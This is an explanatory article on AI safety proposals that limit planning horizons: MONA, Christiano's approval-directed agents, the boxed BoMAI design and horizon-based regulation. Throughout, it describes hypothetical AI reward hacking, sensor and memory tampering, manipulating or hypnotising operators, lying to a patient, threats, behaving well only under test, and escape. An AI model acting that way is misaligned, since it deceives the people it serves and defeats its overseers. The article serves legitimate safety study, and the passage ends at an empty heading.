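# Limiting how far ahead an AI plans: short-horizon proposals under human approval

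## What it means to limit how far and how widely a planner looks

Short-horizon planning under human approval is a family of AI safety proposals in which an AI system suggests the next step, or the next few steps, towards a goal. A person decides whether to go ahead, and then the system, another program or a human worker carries out the work. The person remains responsible for thinking about the long term. If the task is to reorganise a warehouse over a year, the AI may propose this week's change to the shelving, and the manager has to judge whether it helps the whole reorganisation before approving it.

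The plan generator is the AI component that proposes actions or plans. The approver is the person who judges a proposal before anyone knows its results; a trusted model can stand in for that person. A step is one unit of action, and it ends when a reward arrives or the environment responds. One turn of a conversation or one request to a web server is a natural step. The size of the step matters because a "single step" that consists of writing and running a thousand lines of code can easily contain a plan.

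### Three limits that come apart

People who call an AI system short-sighted may mean any of three things.

One is its optimization horizon, which concerns training. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers let a system act, score its actions with a number called the reward, and adjust the system so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Ordinary RL credits an action with more than its own reward. It adds the rewards that follow, up to the end of the episode, which is one complete run of the task. The action at step *i* gets credit for

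r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The optimization horizon is how many steps of this sum the training takes into account. With a horizon of one step only r(i) remains. Suppose action A earns 1 point now and nothing afterwards, while action B earns nothing now and opens the way to 10 points at the next step. Training with a horizon of one reinforces A. With a horizon of two, and γ close to 1, it reinforces B.

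Search depth is how many steps ahead the system explicitly looks while choosing an action. It depends on how the system is used rather than how it was trained. A forum comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. AlphaZero can take its next move directly from its policy network, the neural network that suggests moves, or it can first run a long search through possible continuations. Either way, it outputs one move. An approver who sees only short proposals therefore cannot tell how far ahead the system looked to find them.

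Breadth covers both how many candidate plans a generator considers and how many kinds of means those plans can use. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine a system with the goal of finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. People might approve a plan to rent computing power and search efficiently through possible remedies, but reject a plan to spread robotic laboratories that experiment fast and badly damage the biosphere. The two plans could have the same number of steps, in which case a cap on length would not separate them, but a limit on means might. An example of such a limit is a rule that stops a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files. These rules work best where people already know which actions are dangerous and where there are few ways to reach any given result.

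Tightening one of these limits does not tighten the others. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-horizon training, that an agent can act coherently over many steps even if it was trained on immediate reward alone. Language models, for example, learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), yet they produce whole coherent paragraphs. So the claim that a system "only plans one step ahead" is unclear until the speaker says which limit they mean.

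### What the number of steps does to an approver's job

A plan generator with ten options at every step can produce 10 one-step plans, 100 two-step plans and 1,000,000 six-step plans. With b options at each of d steps, there are b^d plans, so breadth is the base and length is the exponent. Cutting the options from ten to three leaves 729 six-step plans, while keeping all ten and stopping after two steps leaves 100 plans. Real planning problems often have more than ten options per step. A chess player has around 35 legal moves on average, which gives roughly 1.8 billion sequences of six moves.

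An approver reads the plan the system proposes. If the system chose it from ten options, she can also look at the other nine and ask why they were passed over, but with a million options she has no idea what the runner-up was. It is also easier to hide something in a longer plan. A single step contains no pairs of steps, but six steps contain fifteen, and the steps in any pair might work together in a way that neither shows alone.

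Short proposals reduce how much the approver must examine at each step, but they don't narrow where she can end up. If she picks one of ten options six times in a row, she examines only sixty options but still ends up on one of a million possible six-step courses.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Short horizons are mainly supposed to reduce the danger of reward hacking, in which the system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want if he understood it. This happens because the reward measures something slightly different from what the designer meant. The two coincide in chess, where the goal is to win, but they rarely do in conversation or general computer work.

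Single-step reward hacking is taking one undesired action that earns a high reward, as when a builder whose pay depends on passing an inspection paints over a damp patch. Its best-known form in AI is sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief and the user rates the answer highly.

The builder can also persuade the inspector to skip the cellar and then leave it unfinished. Persuading the inspector saves no money by itself, and an unfinished cellar would fail an inspection, so the builder gains only by doing both. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking this way, as an undesired strategy with a high return (the total reward over the episode) in which at least two steps are jointly necessary and individually insufficient.

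Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching: once somebody notices the bad behaviour, the team changes the reward so that the behaviour no longer scores well. This works as long as somebody notices, which gets harder as plans get longer. Early steps can spoil later evaluation, as the builder's chat with the inspector does. An AI agent might tamper with a sensor or shape the test that will grade it. Early steps can also lead the agent into situations unlike any people have experienced, where nobody can confidently predict what the next action will do.

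The remaining reason is motive. Money, access and influence help with almost any goal, but usually only after a delay, so an agent whose training credits it for results far in the future has more to gain from collecting them than an agent credited only for the next step. In *MONA*, a blog post about the same research, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this a particularly dangerous kind of reward hacking. They expect single-step hacks to be merely useless more often, since designers can choose steps small enough that no single one does much harm.

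The blog post lists "single actions are easier to evaluate" and "single-step hacks are less dangerous" as the assumptions on which the approach rests, and the paper presents as a hypothesis the claim that several steps are harder to judge than one. Both assumptions seem plausible for small steps but do not automatically hold for large ones.

Researchers also disagree about how soon the motive for gathering power would appear. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper who leads AGI alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, gave his personal view in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects companies to run RL on trajectories of at most a week or a month, not a year. He thinks a system trained this way would, by default, learn to grab reward within that window and would not develop ambitions that taking over the world would serve. He allows that deception learned on short tasks might carry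 over to long ones. If he is right, the case for short horizons depends less on preventing power-seeking and more on preventing ordinary cheating, since a month gives a system ample time to cheat.

### Where the foresight comes from

An agent that optimizes only for the next reward can still be useful for tasks that take planning, because foresight can enter its training in two ways.

A chess teacher can judge a pupil's knight sacrifice in two ways. He can wait and give it credit if the pupil wins twenty moves later, or he can rate how promising the move looks right after it is played, without seeing the rest of the game. Farquhar and colleagues call the first method foresight-via-optimization and the second foresight-via-reward. Ordinary RL gets most of its power from foresight-via-optimization. The training procedure works backwards from later rewards to the actions that made them possible,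 which amounts to planning even if the agent never searches ahead.

Optimizing for outcomes can reinforce a sacrifice that no coach would have understood. When the coach marks each move instead, a move whose point the coach cannot see earns nothing, however well it would have turned out. An approver's judgement therefore limits which strategies training can teach, and it excludes brilliant strategies along with harmful ones. The agent can still do things a human would not have done. It may work faster and on a larger scale than any person, or find a new strategy and explain to the approver why it should work. The approver can still be wrong, and the agent still gains by making its current step look better than it is.

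The filter works only if the marks don't depend on what happened afterwards. If the coach looks at the final score, the result affects the marks, and training can again favour moves the coach never understood. Non-myopic approval is a reward for how useful an action seems for the future, given without looking at what the action led to. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the method in the Google DeepMind paper, combines this approval with an optimization horizon of one step.

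In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed relying on the approver's foresight rather than the agent's, in an essay now available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly a person named Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which picks actions for their consequences whether or not Hugh could have foreseen them. In chess, Arthur would make the moves Hugh would think good, even if a goal-directed player would choose different moves to win.

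Christiano acknowledges an obvious drawback of this approach. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both himself and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision. Hugh still has a reason to use Arthur instead of doing the work himself, because most of the ratings are hypothetical. Arthur may have only a fraction of a second to make a choice, but he can predict how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought, with help from assistants and powerful computers. The predicted ratings can even cover Arthur's small internal choices, such as which line of a chess game to explore next. Christiano thought that a system built from many such judgements could be much smarter than Hugh.

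He also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes listless, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could fix it. How Hugh rates actions still matters. In one of his examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate driving onto a bridge that collapses far lower than being too cautious, or reward a crossing only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

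Christiano's version is looser than MONA in one respect. He lists hindsight among the resources the imagined Hugh might use, but real outcomes are the one thing a MONA approver must not consider.

Christiano left several questions open, and thought the most important was whether anyone could build a capable approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it. A sympathetic reassessment, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), raises two further problems without offering a solution to either. First, useful work might involve billions or trillions of plan evaluations, far more than people could perform. A learned imitation of the approver would have to do most of the judging, and nobody knows what happens when its judgments diverge from the person's. Second, an approver who has never heard of the physics in a proposal cannot judge whether the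 proposal is any good.

### Two questions for every case

People can still chain short proposals into a long strategy by approving one modest step after another without anyone examining the whole. This is already a practical concern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes today's safety controls as largely built around single actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. While using a model internally that works for long periods on its own, the company found that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Because that model was designed for long tasks, the episode is a test of step-by-step approval and provides little evidence about short-horizon training. But Farquhar and colleagues concede a similar gap in their own method, since the path to a disastrous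 multi-step hack might also be the one that seems best to people at each step.

The other question is how much the limit reduces performance. A survey of AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), describes several milder restrictions, including replanning after each short stretch, subgoals that someone can check, and caps on spending or on calls to outside tools. It finds that they typically make agents more predictable but sacrifice some autonomy and quality of results. The size of the loss should depend on the task. Requiring approval may do little more than slow the system down when a competent person can see the point of every good move, but if the best moves baffle experts, the approver will reject the very moves that make a superhuman planner useful.

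## A boxed agent that plans only to the end of one session

MONA cuts an agent's optimization horizon to a single step. An earlier design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), lets the agent plan across a whole conversation but prevents anything outside the conversation from changing its score. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, where "unambitious" means that the agent has no reason to seek power in the outside world. BoMAI is a theoretical model, precise enough for its designers to prove things about it, but nobody could run it as written because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative versions of it.

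### The room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door and a human operator inside. At each step the computer displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A session, or episode, has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. If the operator wants to leave early, she presses a button, and the computer immediately runs through the remaining steps, with a reward of 0 for each, before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator comes in and starts the next session.

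Suppose the operator gives the agent a reward of 0.5 at each of the first 12 steps of a 20-step session, then leaves. The agent's total reward for the session is 6, whatever she does afterwards.

No information may leave the room while a session is running. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. The operator types by blocking laser beams and cannot reach the computer, which sits in the concrete wall. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

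The optimization horizon is the rest of the current session. As in ordinary RL, the agent maximizes total reward up to the end of the episode, and in this case it does not discount later steps. It remembers earlier sessions and uses them to make predictions, but it gives no weight to rewards in later sessions. Breadth has no limit except the length of the text.

The operator is there because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, have no automatic score. She is not an approver in the sense that MONA requires, and Cohen and colleagues say that putting a human in the loop is not a safety measure in their design. The agent also learns from a second person, the mentor, who takes over for whole sessions and chooses the actions. The agent calls on him more often when it expects to learn more from him, so his sessions become rarer as it learns.

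### Why power outside the room earns nothing

An agent that maximizes reward over an unlimited future has a reason to take control of whatever produces the reward, and to stop people from taking it back. Such an agent might be able to persuade the operator to build a second AI system that would do both on its behalf.

The plan is useless to BoMAI because the operator has to leave the room to build anything, and opening the door ends the session. The agent is trying to maximize only the rewards it receives before then, so nothing the second system did afterward, even conquering the world, would add to its total. If the operator left early to build the system, the agent would lose the rewards for the remaining steps.

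The argument allows the agent to understand the world outside the room. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, said that a sufficiently intelligent BoMAI would understand how its actions affected the whole universe but would care only about their effects inside the room.

The agent might still have a reason to influence events after the session, because the computer keeps the session's rewards in memory after the door opens. It might trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes those stored numbers. Tampering could greatly increase the reward the agent expects if its world-model, which predicts events and rewards, treats the reward as the number in memory, but would achieve nothing if the model treats it as the number the operator typed. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered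 with the memory, so the agent cannot learn from ordinary experience which is right.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models that need little memory during a session. Each candidate model has only ℓ cells of memory while a session is running, but unlimited memory between sessions. The agent's initial confidence in a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world stands still during a session can calculate outside events after the session ends. A model in which outside events feed back into the session's rewards has to track them in the limited memory, so it needs more cells and starts with lower confidence. Ten extra cells reduce the initial confidence by a factor of 1,024 if β is one half, and by a factor of ten billion if β is one tenth.

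### What the theorem proves

A world-model is "benign", in the paper's terms, if the rewards it predicts for a session do not depend on outside events that the agent's own actions in that session brought about. An agent planning with a benign model has nothing to gain outside. The safety theorem is

lim(β→0) P[from some session onwards, the agent's world-model is always benign] = 1

If the penalty on memory is severe enough, the probability that the agent eventually becomes unambitious and stays that way can be as close to 1 as desired. The word "asymptotically" in the title refers to this eventual, lasting change.

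The proof assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers from the beginning, which is why the agent is impossibly large. It also relies on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption, that any sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory during a session than the true model does. Under these assumptions, the agent's model eventually becomes accurate about the events the agent actually experiences. A strong enough penalty on memory use eventually rules out models that need more memory than the true one, which by assumption include all the accurate but dangerous models. The result also depends on the room being sealed and the computer not being tampered with.

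The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Larger environments generally went with larger networks. The widest layer had 20 units for a task with two state variables and 1,600 for one with 24. But for a different version of that 24-variable task, it had only 400 units, so something besides the size of the environment matters. Cohen and colleagues claim only that the assumption can be tested, and they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be much closer to what the proof requires.

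A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per session, on average, as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better than any human, but they offer this as speculation.

Neither theorem limits how long the agent takes to become safe, so it could do damage first. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that the agent would learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Paul Christiano raised a related objection in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post in which Cohen offered prizes for criticism of an earlier version of the proof. Christiano argued that a model that leads the agent to tamper with its memory makes a wrong prediction each time the agent acts on it, and so loses credibility. The agent could therefore act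 on such a model only finitely many times, even without special treatment of memory. A guarantee about the limit is easy to obtain if it permits a finite number of disasters. Cohen answered that his proof was meant to discredit the dangerous models before the agent acted on them. Christiano doubted that it achieved this, since other models could cause similar trouble.

I think the incentive argument is the stronger part of the work, and it doesn't depend on the impossible algorithm. A developer could put an ordinary RL agent in a sealed room and reward it one session at a time. In the 2024 interview, Cohen said that people can build such an agent, but he did not claim it would be convenient to use. But the theorem would not cover it, because a practical agent would learn its world-model in some other way.

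### When the operator acts on the advice

In Cohen's example of how to use BoMAI, an eminent cancer researcher enters the room and asks for a research proposal. She reads it, scores it and goes back to her laboratory to test it. If it fails, she returns for another session. Cohen thought this would probably produce a correct idea eventually, because she would learn from each failure and become harder to fool.

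The agent never plans beyond the current afternoon, even though the project could last for years. The researcher remembers what failed, decides what to ask next and keeps the goal of curing cancer in mind, so she can connect the short sessions into a long plan.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent's advice is correct. The agent earns reward for a convincing proposal, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognize it. They consider bad advice tolerable because people can notice it, change the setup and try again. For example, a team could spend the next session asking for the best argument against the proposal. Wei Dai, another participant in the forum discussion, objected that this argument would also be designed to sound good, so the team would need a rebuttal of it too, and the number of arguments to check would grow exponentially.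 Cohen accepted this but hoped operators would get better at spotting bad reasoning, until sound reasoning became the agent's easiest way to convince them.

Dai worried more about the persuasion itself. He put the chance above 90% that, with enough exchanges of sufficient length, the highest-scoring strategy would be hypnosis or something like it. The agent might talk the operator into a world view that makes her generous with rewards, and she might then leave the room and spread it. In the previous section's terms, this is multi-step reward hacking within one session, since the early exchanges win her over and the later ones collect the reward. The agent would not be aiming for her to spread the world view, but the damage could still be serious.

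Cohen thought an outcome as extreme as extinction was unlikely when nothing was steering towards it. He suggested dividing the room and having a second operator watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with the power only to end the session. If that failed, people could adjust the setup and try again. Dai replied that repeatedly restarting the agent after blocking one kind of manipulation would give it more chances to find a catastrophic kind than abandoning the design at the first sign of trouble would. They didn't settle this. I think Dai is right that the theorem gives little reassurance here, since it rules out a motive for causing harm outside the room but doesn't rule out accidental harm.

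The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this a weak threat, because the agent can only act on the world through her, and she can go home and do nothing. But she has to recognize the threat to respond this way, and she then loses all the useful advice from the session.

### Tasks that do not fit into a session

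Dai gave an example of a task where the setup rewards the agent for lying. Someone enters the room, describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If she does and the agent says so, she leaves at once and the agent gets 0 reward for every remaining step, so it gets more reward by telling her that she is fine.

Cohen conceded that the agent can only do tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room. The operator can score whether an answer to a hard question sounds plausible, but not whether it is true. Nor can the operator reward a drug proposal for how the clinical trial went, or a business plan for the following year's profits. Some tasks could be checked automatically inside the room. Cohen imagined a machine that makes a protein from the agent's instructions and measures how it behaves, though he noted that safety would then depend more on the room's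 seal.

A longer session would allow more ambitious tasks, but it would also give the agent more time to manipulate the operator. The arrangement is also slow, and Cohen said in the interview that a boxed agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. Christiano objected that a person relying on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

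### Regulating agents by how far ahead they plan

If businesses have good reasons to avoid the box, somebody may have to stop them from building long-horizon agents instead. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science* whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, singles out "long-term planning agents". The definition, as the interviewer read it to Cohen, covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. RL agents built to maximize reward over a long horizon are the central example. BoMAI would presumably fall outside the definition if its sessions were short, but the definition doesn't include a threshold for what counts as a long horizon.

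Cohen, Kolt and colleagues mainly propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen said a government might decide which systems to ban by listing the abilities that would let an agent escape human control, then estimating the computing power and training needed to produce them. He mentioned a threshold of 10 to the "20 something" operations, then said it might be 10 to the "30 something". The ban would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, and governments could relax the rules once scientists knew how to make long-term planners safe. Cohen admitted that the ban would catch some harmless systems in the meantime.

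The case for a ban rather than a safety test is that testers can find out whether an agent would escape only by giving it an opportunity. The agent may take a real opportunity, but an advanced agent may recognize a fake one and behave well until deployment. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, sets out the same dilemma. Cohen warned that fake opportunities could work for years, and support hundreds of papers, before failing on the first system able to recognize them.

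An agent's horizon is just as hard to tell from its behaviour. An agent seeking reward a year from now may give the same helpful answer today as one seeking immediate reward. A regulator would need to know what the developer rewarded and over what period, and even that may not clearly establish the agent's horizon. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but capable mainly because they imitate human text.

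*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes looking at how long a sequence of actions an agent carries out autonomously rather than at its training compute, because it considers compute a poor guide to the risks of long-term planning. Outsiders can count actions more easily than they can inspect a training process. But an agent trained to pursue distant goals would look short-range on this measure if a person approved each of its steps.

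California's SB 1047 took a different approach to the danger, focusing on AI that could cause mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage. Cohen said in his interview, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, that it was not really about loss of control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month. Rules based on planning horizon would also need information that regulators have often lacked. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* reports that until recently there was no reliable public information even about which organizations were building agents or how they evaluated the agents' safety.

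## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval: how the method works

BoMAI's agent maximizes its total reward for a session, so it can use early exchanges to win the operator over and collect the reward in later ones. MONA prevents this by having the agent optimize only one step ahead, and it relies on the approver to judge longer-term consequences. Farquhar and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

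### Three objectives

At step *i*, ordinary RL maximizes the expected sum r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … up to the end of the task, and myopic optimization keeps only r(i). MONA adds the approval to that first term:

r_I(i) + r_A(i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, which the environment gives for the step itself, and r_A is the approver's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that r_I will often be zero for intermediate steps, because they don't yet achieve the outcome. Nearly all the guidance then comes from the approval. In practice, a rater may give a single number that covers both parts.

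The approval can come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, a model trained to predict those ratings, or a language model that applies written principles. Assessing an action can take a lot of work, because this happens during training and the finished agent doesn't have to wait for it. A developer could even commission a research project to assess one kind of action. The agent may explain its action before the approver rates it. This helps the approver understand the action, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also gives the agent more opportunity to make a bad action sound good.

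The approval can't depend on real outcomes, so developers have to give up a convenient way of scoring steps automatically. In that method, a program completes the task many times from a given step and scores the step by how often it succeeds, so the score depends on outcomes even though it looks like a judgement of the step itself.

### A three-step example

Suppose a task has three steps, γ is 1, and the agent can choose among three actions.

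- A earns 1 point whenever the agent takes it.
- B costs 1 point. If the agent takes B in both of the first two steps, it can earn 10 in the third.
- C is available only at the start and earns 0. It corrupts the measure of success, so the two later steps each record 10 points although nothing useful gets done.

| Training method | Actions | Recorded reward, without approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
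| Ordinary RL | C, then two useless steps | 20 | 0 |
| Myopic optimization alone | A, A, A | 3 | 3 |
| MONA, approver gives B 5 points each time | B, B, then the 10 | 8 | 8 |
| MONA, approver sees no use in B | A, A, A | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary RL compares total rewards over whole courses of action, so it prefers C, which leads to 20, over B with 8 and A with 3. Myopic optimization compares only immediate rewards, which are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. If an approver understands why B is useful and gives it 5, its score rises to 4, and the agent takes it twice. At the third step the 10 points are an immediate reward, so the agent collects them without needing approval.

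The approver doesn't have to estimate B's value accurately, since any estimate above 2 points ranks it above A. She doesn't have to recognize C as a hack either. She gives it no approval because she can't see how it helps, and the 20 points it would eventually record don't affect the agent's choice. But if she can't see how B helps, she gives it no approval either, and the agent misses a plan worth 8 points.

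### What the agent gains by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a drawing with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could raise the agent's score. On the diagram, this means a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the decision.

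Under ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state and reward. The action at step one affects the situation at step two, which affects the reward there and the situation at step three. A MONA agent's actions affect the future in the same way, but later rewards don't count towards the action at step one, so no path through the future leads to anything that counts towards it. The theorem follows from this. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the present state (the situation the action directly brings about), the immediate reward and the approval, but not over later states or rewards.

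Even if the agent knows exactly how C would affect the measure, it gains nothing by taking C, because the points would go to later steps. It does gain by making the approver think well of its current action, and the theorem does not rule out that incentive.

Removing an incentive is also weaker than adding a penalty. Filan raised the case in which the first move of a hack scores the same as the honest move. Training then favours neither, and the result depends on what the model tends to try. Lindner replied that exact ties are unlikely, because the preparations for a hack usually look odd to a person, who would mark them a little lower even without working out their purpose. In the example, C loses to A by one point if the approver gives no credit to anything. If C also earned 1, the two would tie unless the approver marked C down for looking odd.

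### Six ways to construct the approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The approval depends more on the results the agent would actually get in methods further down the list.

The safest approver imagines finishing the task herself after the agent's action, and approves the action if it would help her do so. She approves B only if she would know to follow it with another B and could then collect the 10 points. The agent can't earn approval for a plan she couldn't carry out, so much of a more capable agent's ability goes unused.

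Judging a plan is usually easier than devising and executing one. So the approver can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, without watching what it does next. She can credit B even if only the agent has the skill for the third step, provided she sees why the plan should work. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to often be the right choice, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. Lindner told Filan that he often recognizes a research proposal as a great idea even though he would not have thought of it himself. He hopes an agent trained on such judgements could become a much better researcher than he is.

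The approver can also delegate the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on outcomes. The approver then doesn't have to understand a plan, as long as the predictor does. Suppose the traders bet on the recorded score and one of them works out how C affects the measure. The market will forecast 20 points for C, and the approver will reward the hack without understanding why the forecast is so high.

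The approver could instead finish the task herself, in an accurate simulator or the real environment, and base her approval on the score she gets. This blocks hacks that need strange later moves, because she is very unlikely to make them. But C needs no special moves after the first, so when she carries on as usual, the corrupted measure shows 20 and C gets the highest approval. The agent also has an incentive to nudge her towards completing a hack without noticing. Something similar happened in one of the paper's experiments, where a fixed model took the approver's place.

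If the agent finishes the task in the simulator instead, it can make the strange moves too. A perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary RL, but real simulators leave things out, and the agent has no reason to exploit what is missing. The last construction on the list replays the whole task in the real environment, and the approver then does the same calculation on the final reward as ordinary RL, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary RL and removes its safety benefit.

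The paper's two theorems about performance concern the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, one-step training finds a policy that is best for the whole task, so a short horizon doesn't limit performance by itself. But "best" here means earning the most recorded reward. In the example, that policy starts with C, so approval that is ideal in this sense would bring the hack back.

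The other theorem covers the case where approval equals the future reward that a particular expert would collect. The agent then earns at least as much recorded reward as the expert. It can earn more by improving on the expert's choice at each step, while a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

Nobody has yet measured the whole range of constructions in a realistic setting, but *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) begins to test learned approvers in a small simulated world.

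### Choosing the step and the horizon

A step can be one click or a day's work. Lindner, speaking to Filan, advised choosing the largest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people could not recover. A larger step gives the agent more room to find good strategies, but the approver must still be able to judge it. A developer might stop a research agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. Developers would have to work out what harm the model could do in a given time, and test how accurately approvers judge work of that length.

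How long a step can safely be depends on the agent. A weak system may be safe with long steps, but Farquhar and colleagues think a strongly superhuman one may need very short steps, and they don't know how short. Very short steps are also inconvenient for the approver. In replies under their blog post, they discuss an agent that operates a computer, and suggest letting it take perhaps 100 actions, such as button clicks, before each approval. They would also show the approver the immediate result, though not how the rest of the task turns out. Showing the immediate result is compatible with the theorem, which already counts the present state among the things the agent can gain by influencing.

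Such an agent can still succeed if its approver is inattentive. If she approves a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the agent should be booking a table, she can approve going back at the next step and then approve the "Book" link. The agent wastes some clicks but still books the table.

A developer can also keep the step size fixed and lengthen the horizon. In the M-step variant the agent maximizes

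r_I(i) + γ·r_I(i+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r_I(i+M−1) + r_A

where r_A is now the approval for the position the agent reaches after M steps. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and extending it to the end of the task gives ordinary RL. (The formula in the paper includes one more reward, but the paper also treats a horizon of one as MONA.)

Lowering γ would also make the agent short-sighted, but large distant rewards could still influence its choices. In the three-step example with γ at 0.5, C is worth 7.5 points and three As are worth 1.75, so ordinary RL still picks C. A fixed horizon keeps nearby rewards at nearly full value and excludes later ones from the sum.

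As the horizon gets longer, the agent may be able to find a hack before it can find a good plan. With a horizon of two and no approval, the agent compares 10 points for C with 2 points for two As, and chooses C. The useful plan is rewarded only at the third step, which is past the agent's horizon.

Rewards outside the horizon can also affect a decision indirectly. Suppose the agent considers starting with B. At step two its horizon would include the 10 points at step three, so it would take B again. From step one, it counts −1 and −1, a total of −2. Without the reward at step three, it would take A at step two, and the total would be 0. The reward at step three therefore makes starting with B look worse, even though it lies beyond the horizon of the first decision. Farquhar and colleagues expect such effects to be fairly benign but admit that the effects are hard to predict.

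A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. Lindner gave Filan a counterexample in which one path yields rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the other yields −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the better path by luck and ends with 91. With a horizon of two, it prefers 9 to −9 and ends with −91. With a horizon of three, it takes the better path again.

The same kind of luck can lead an agent into a hack longer than its horizon. The preparatory steps might happen to score well on their own, and the agent could then complete the hack once the payoff came within its horizon, so there is no simple proof that a horizon of M steps rules out longer hacks. Farquhar and colleagues consider stumbling into a hack much less dangerous than searching for one, because they expect such hacks to be hard to find by accident.

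### RLHF and process supervision

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's responses, and developers train it to earn higher ratings. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as currently practised is "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimize one response at a time. But if the model acts over many steps and a developer passes the final rating back through all of them, that is ordinary RL, even if people supply the rating. With MONA, developers also ask the rater explicitly whether an action will help later, and can combine her answer with a reward from the environment, such as whether a program runs. Neither method prevents sycophancy, because a flattering response takes only one step.

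Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps of a piece of work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution, rather than on the result alone. The term used to cover the idea behind MONA as well. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an earlier forum post, describes an approach in which developers never pass a training signal through a sequence where the AI acts in the real world and the consequences play out. Its author later added a note that people now also call this idea MONA.

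The meaning of "process supervision" has since shifted. Lindner said that people who train reasoning models now typically use the term for rewards on individual steps, while still optimizing the sum of those rewards. For example, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of training methods, includes one that combines step scores with the results of running test cases.

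In the three-step example, the same approval leads to opposite choices under the two methods. Suppose the approver gives B 5 points each time and training maximizes the sum of all rewards. The useful plan now totals 18 points, 8 from the task and 10 from the approver. C still totals 20, so this training favours C, while MONA favours B. Raising the approval for B above 6 would make this training favour B too, but the developer would have to know how much C could earn to choose that number.

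Step scores can even make a hack harder to notice. When training optimizes the sum of step scores and an outcome reward, the agent does best with a process that looks good and gets a high final score, whether or not the work is sound. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, lists MONA as a response to deception and treats it as a separate remedy from rewarding individual tool calls (an agent's requests to outside programs).

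### Misled approvers and other limits

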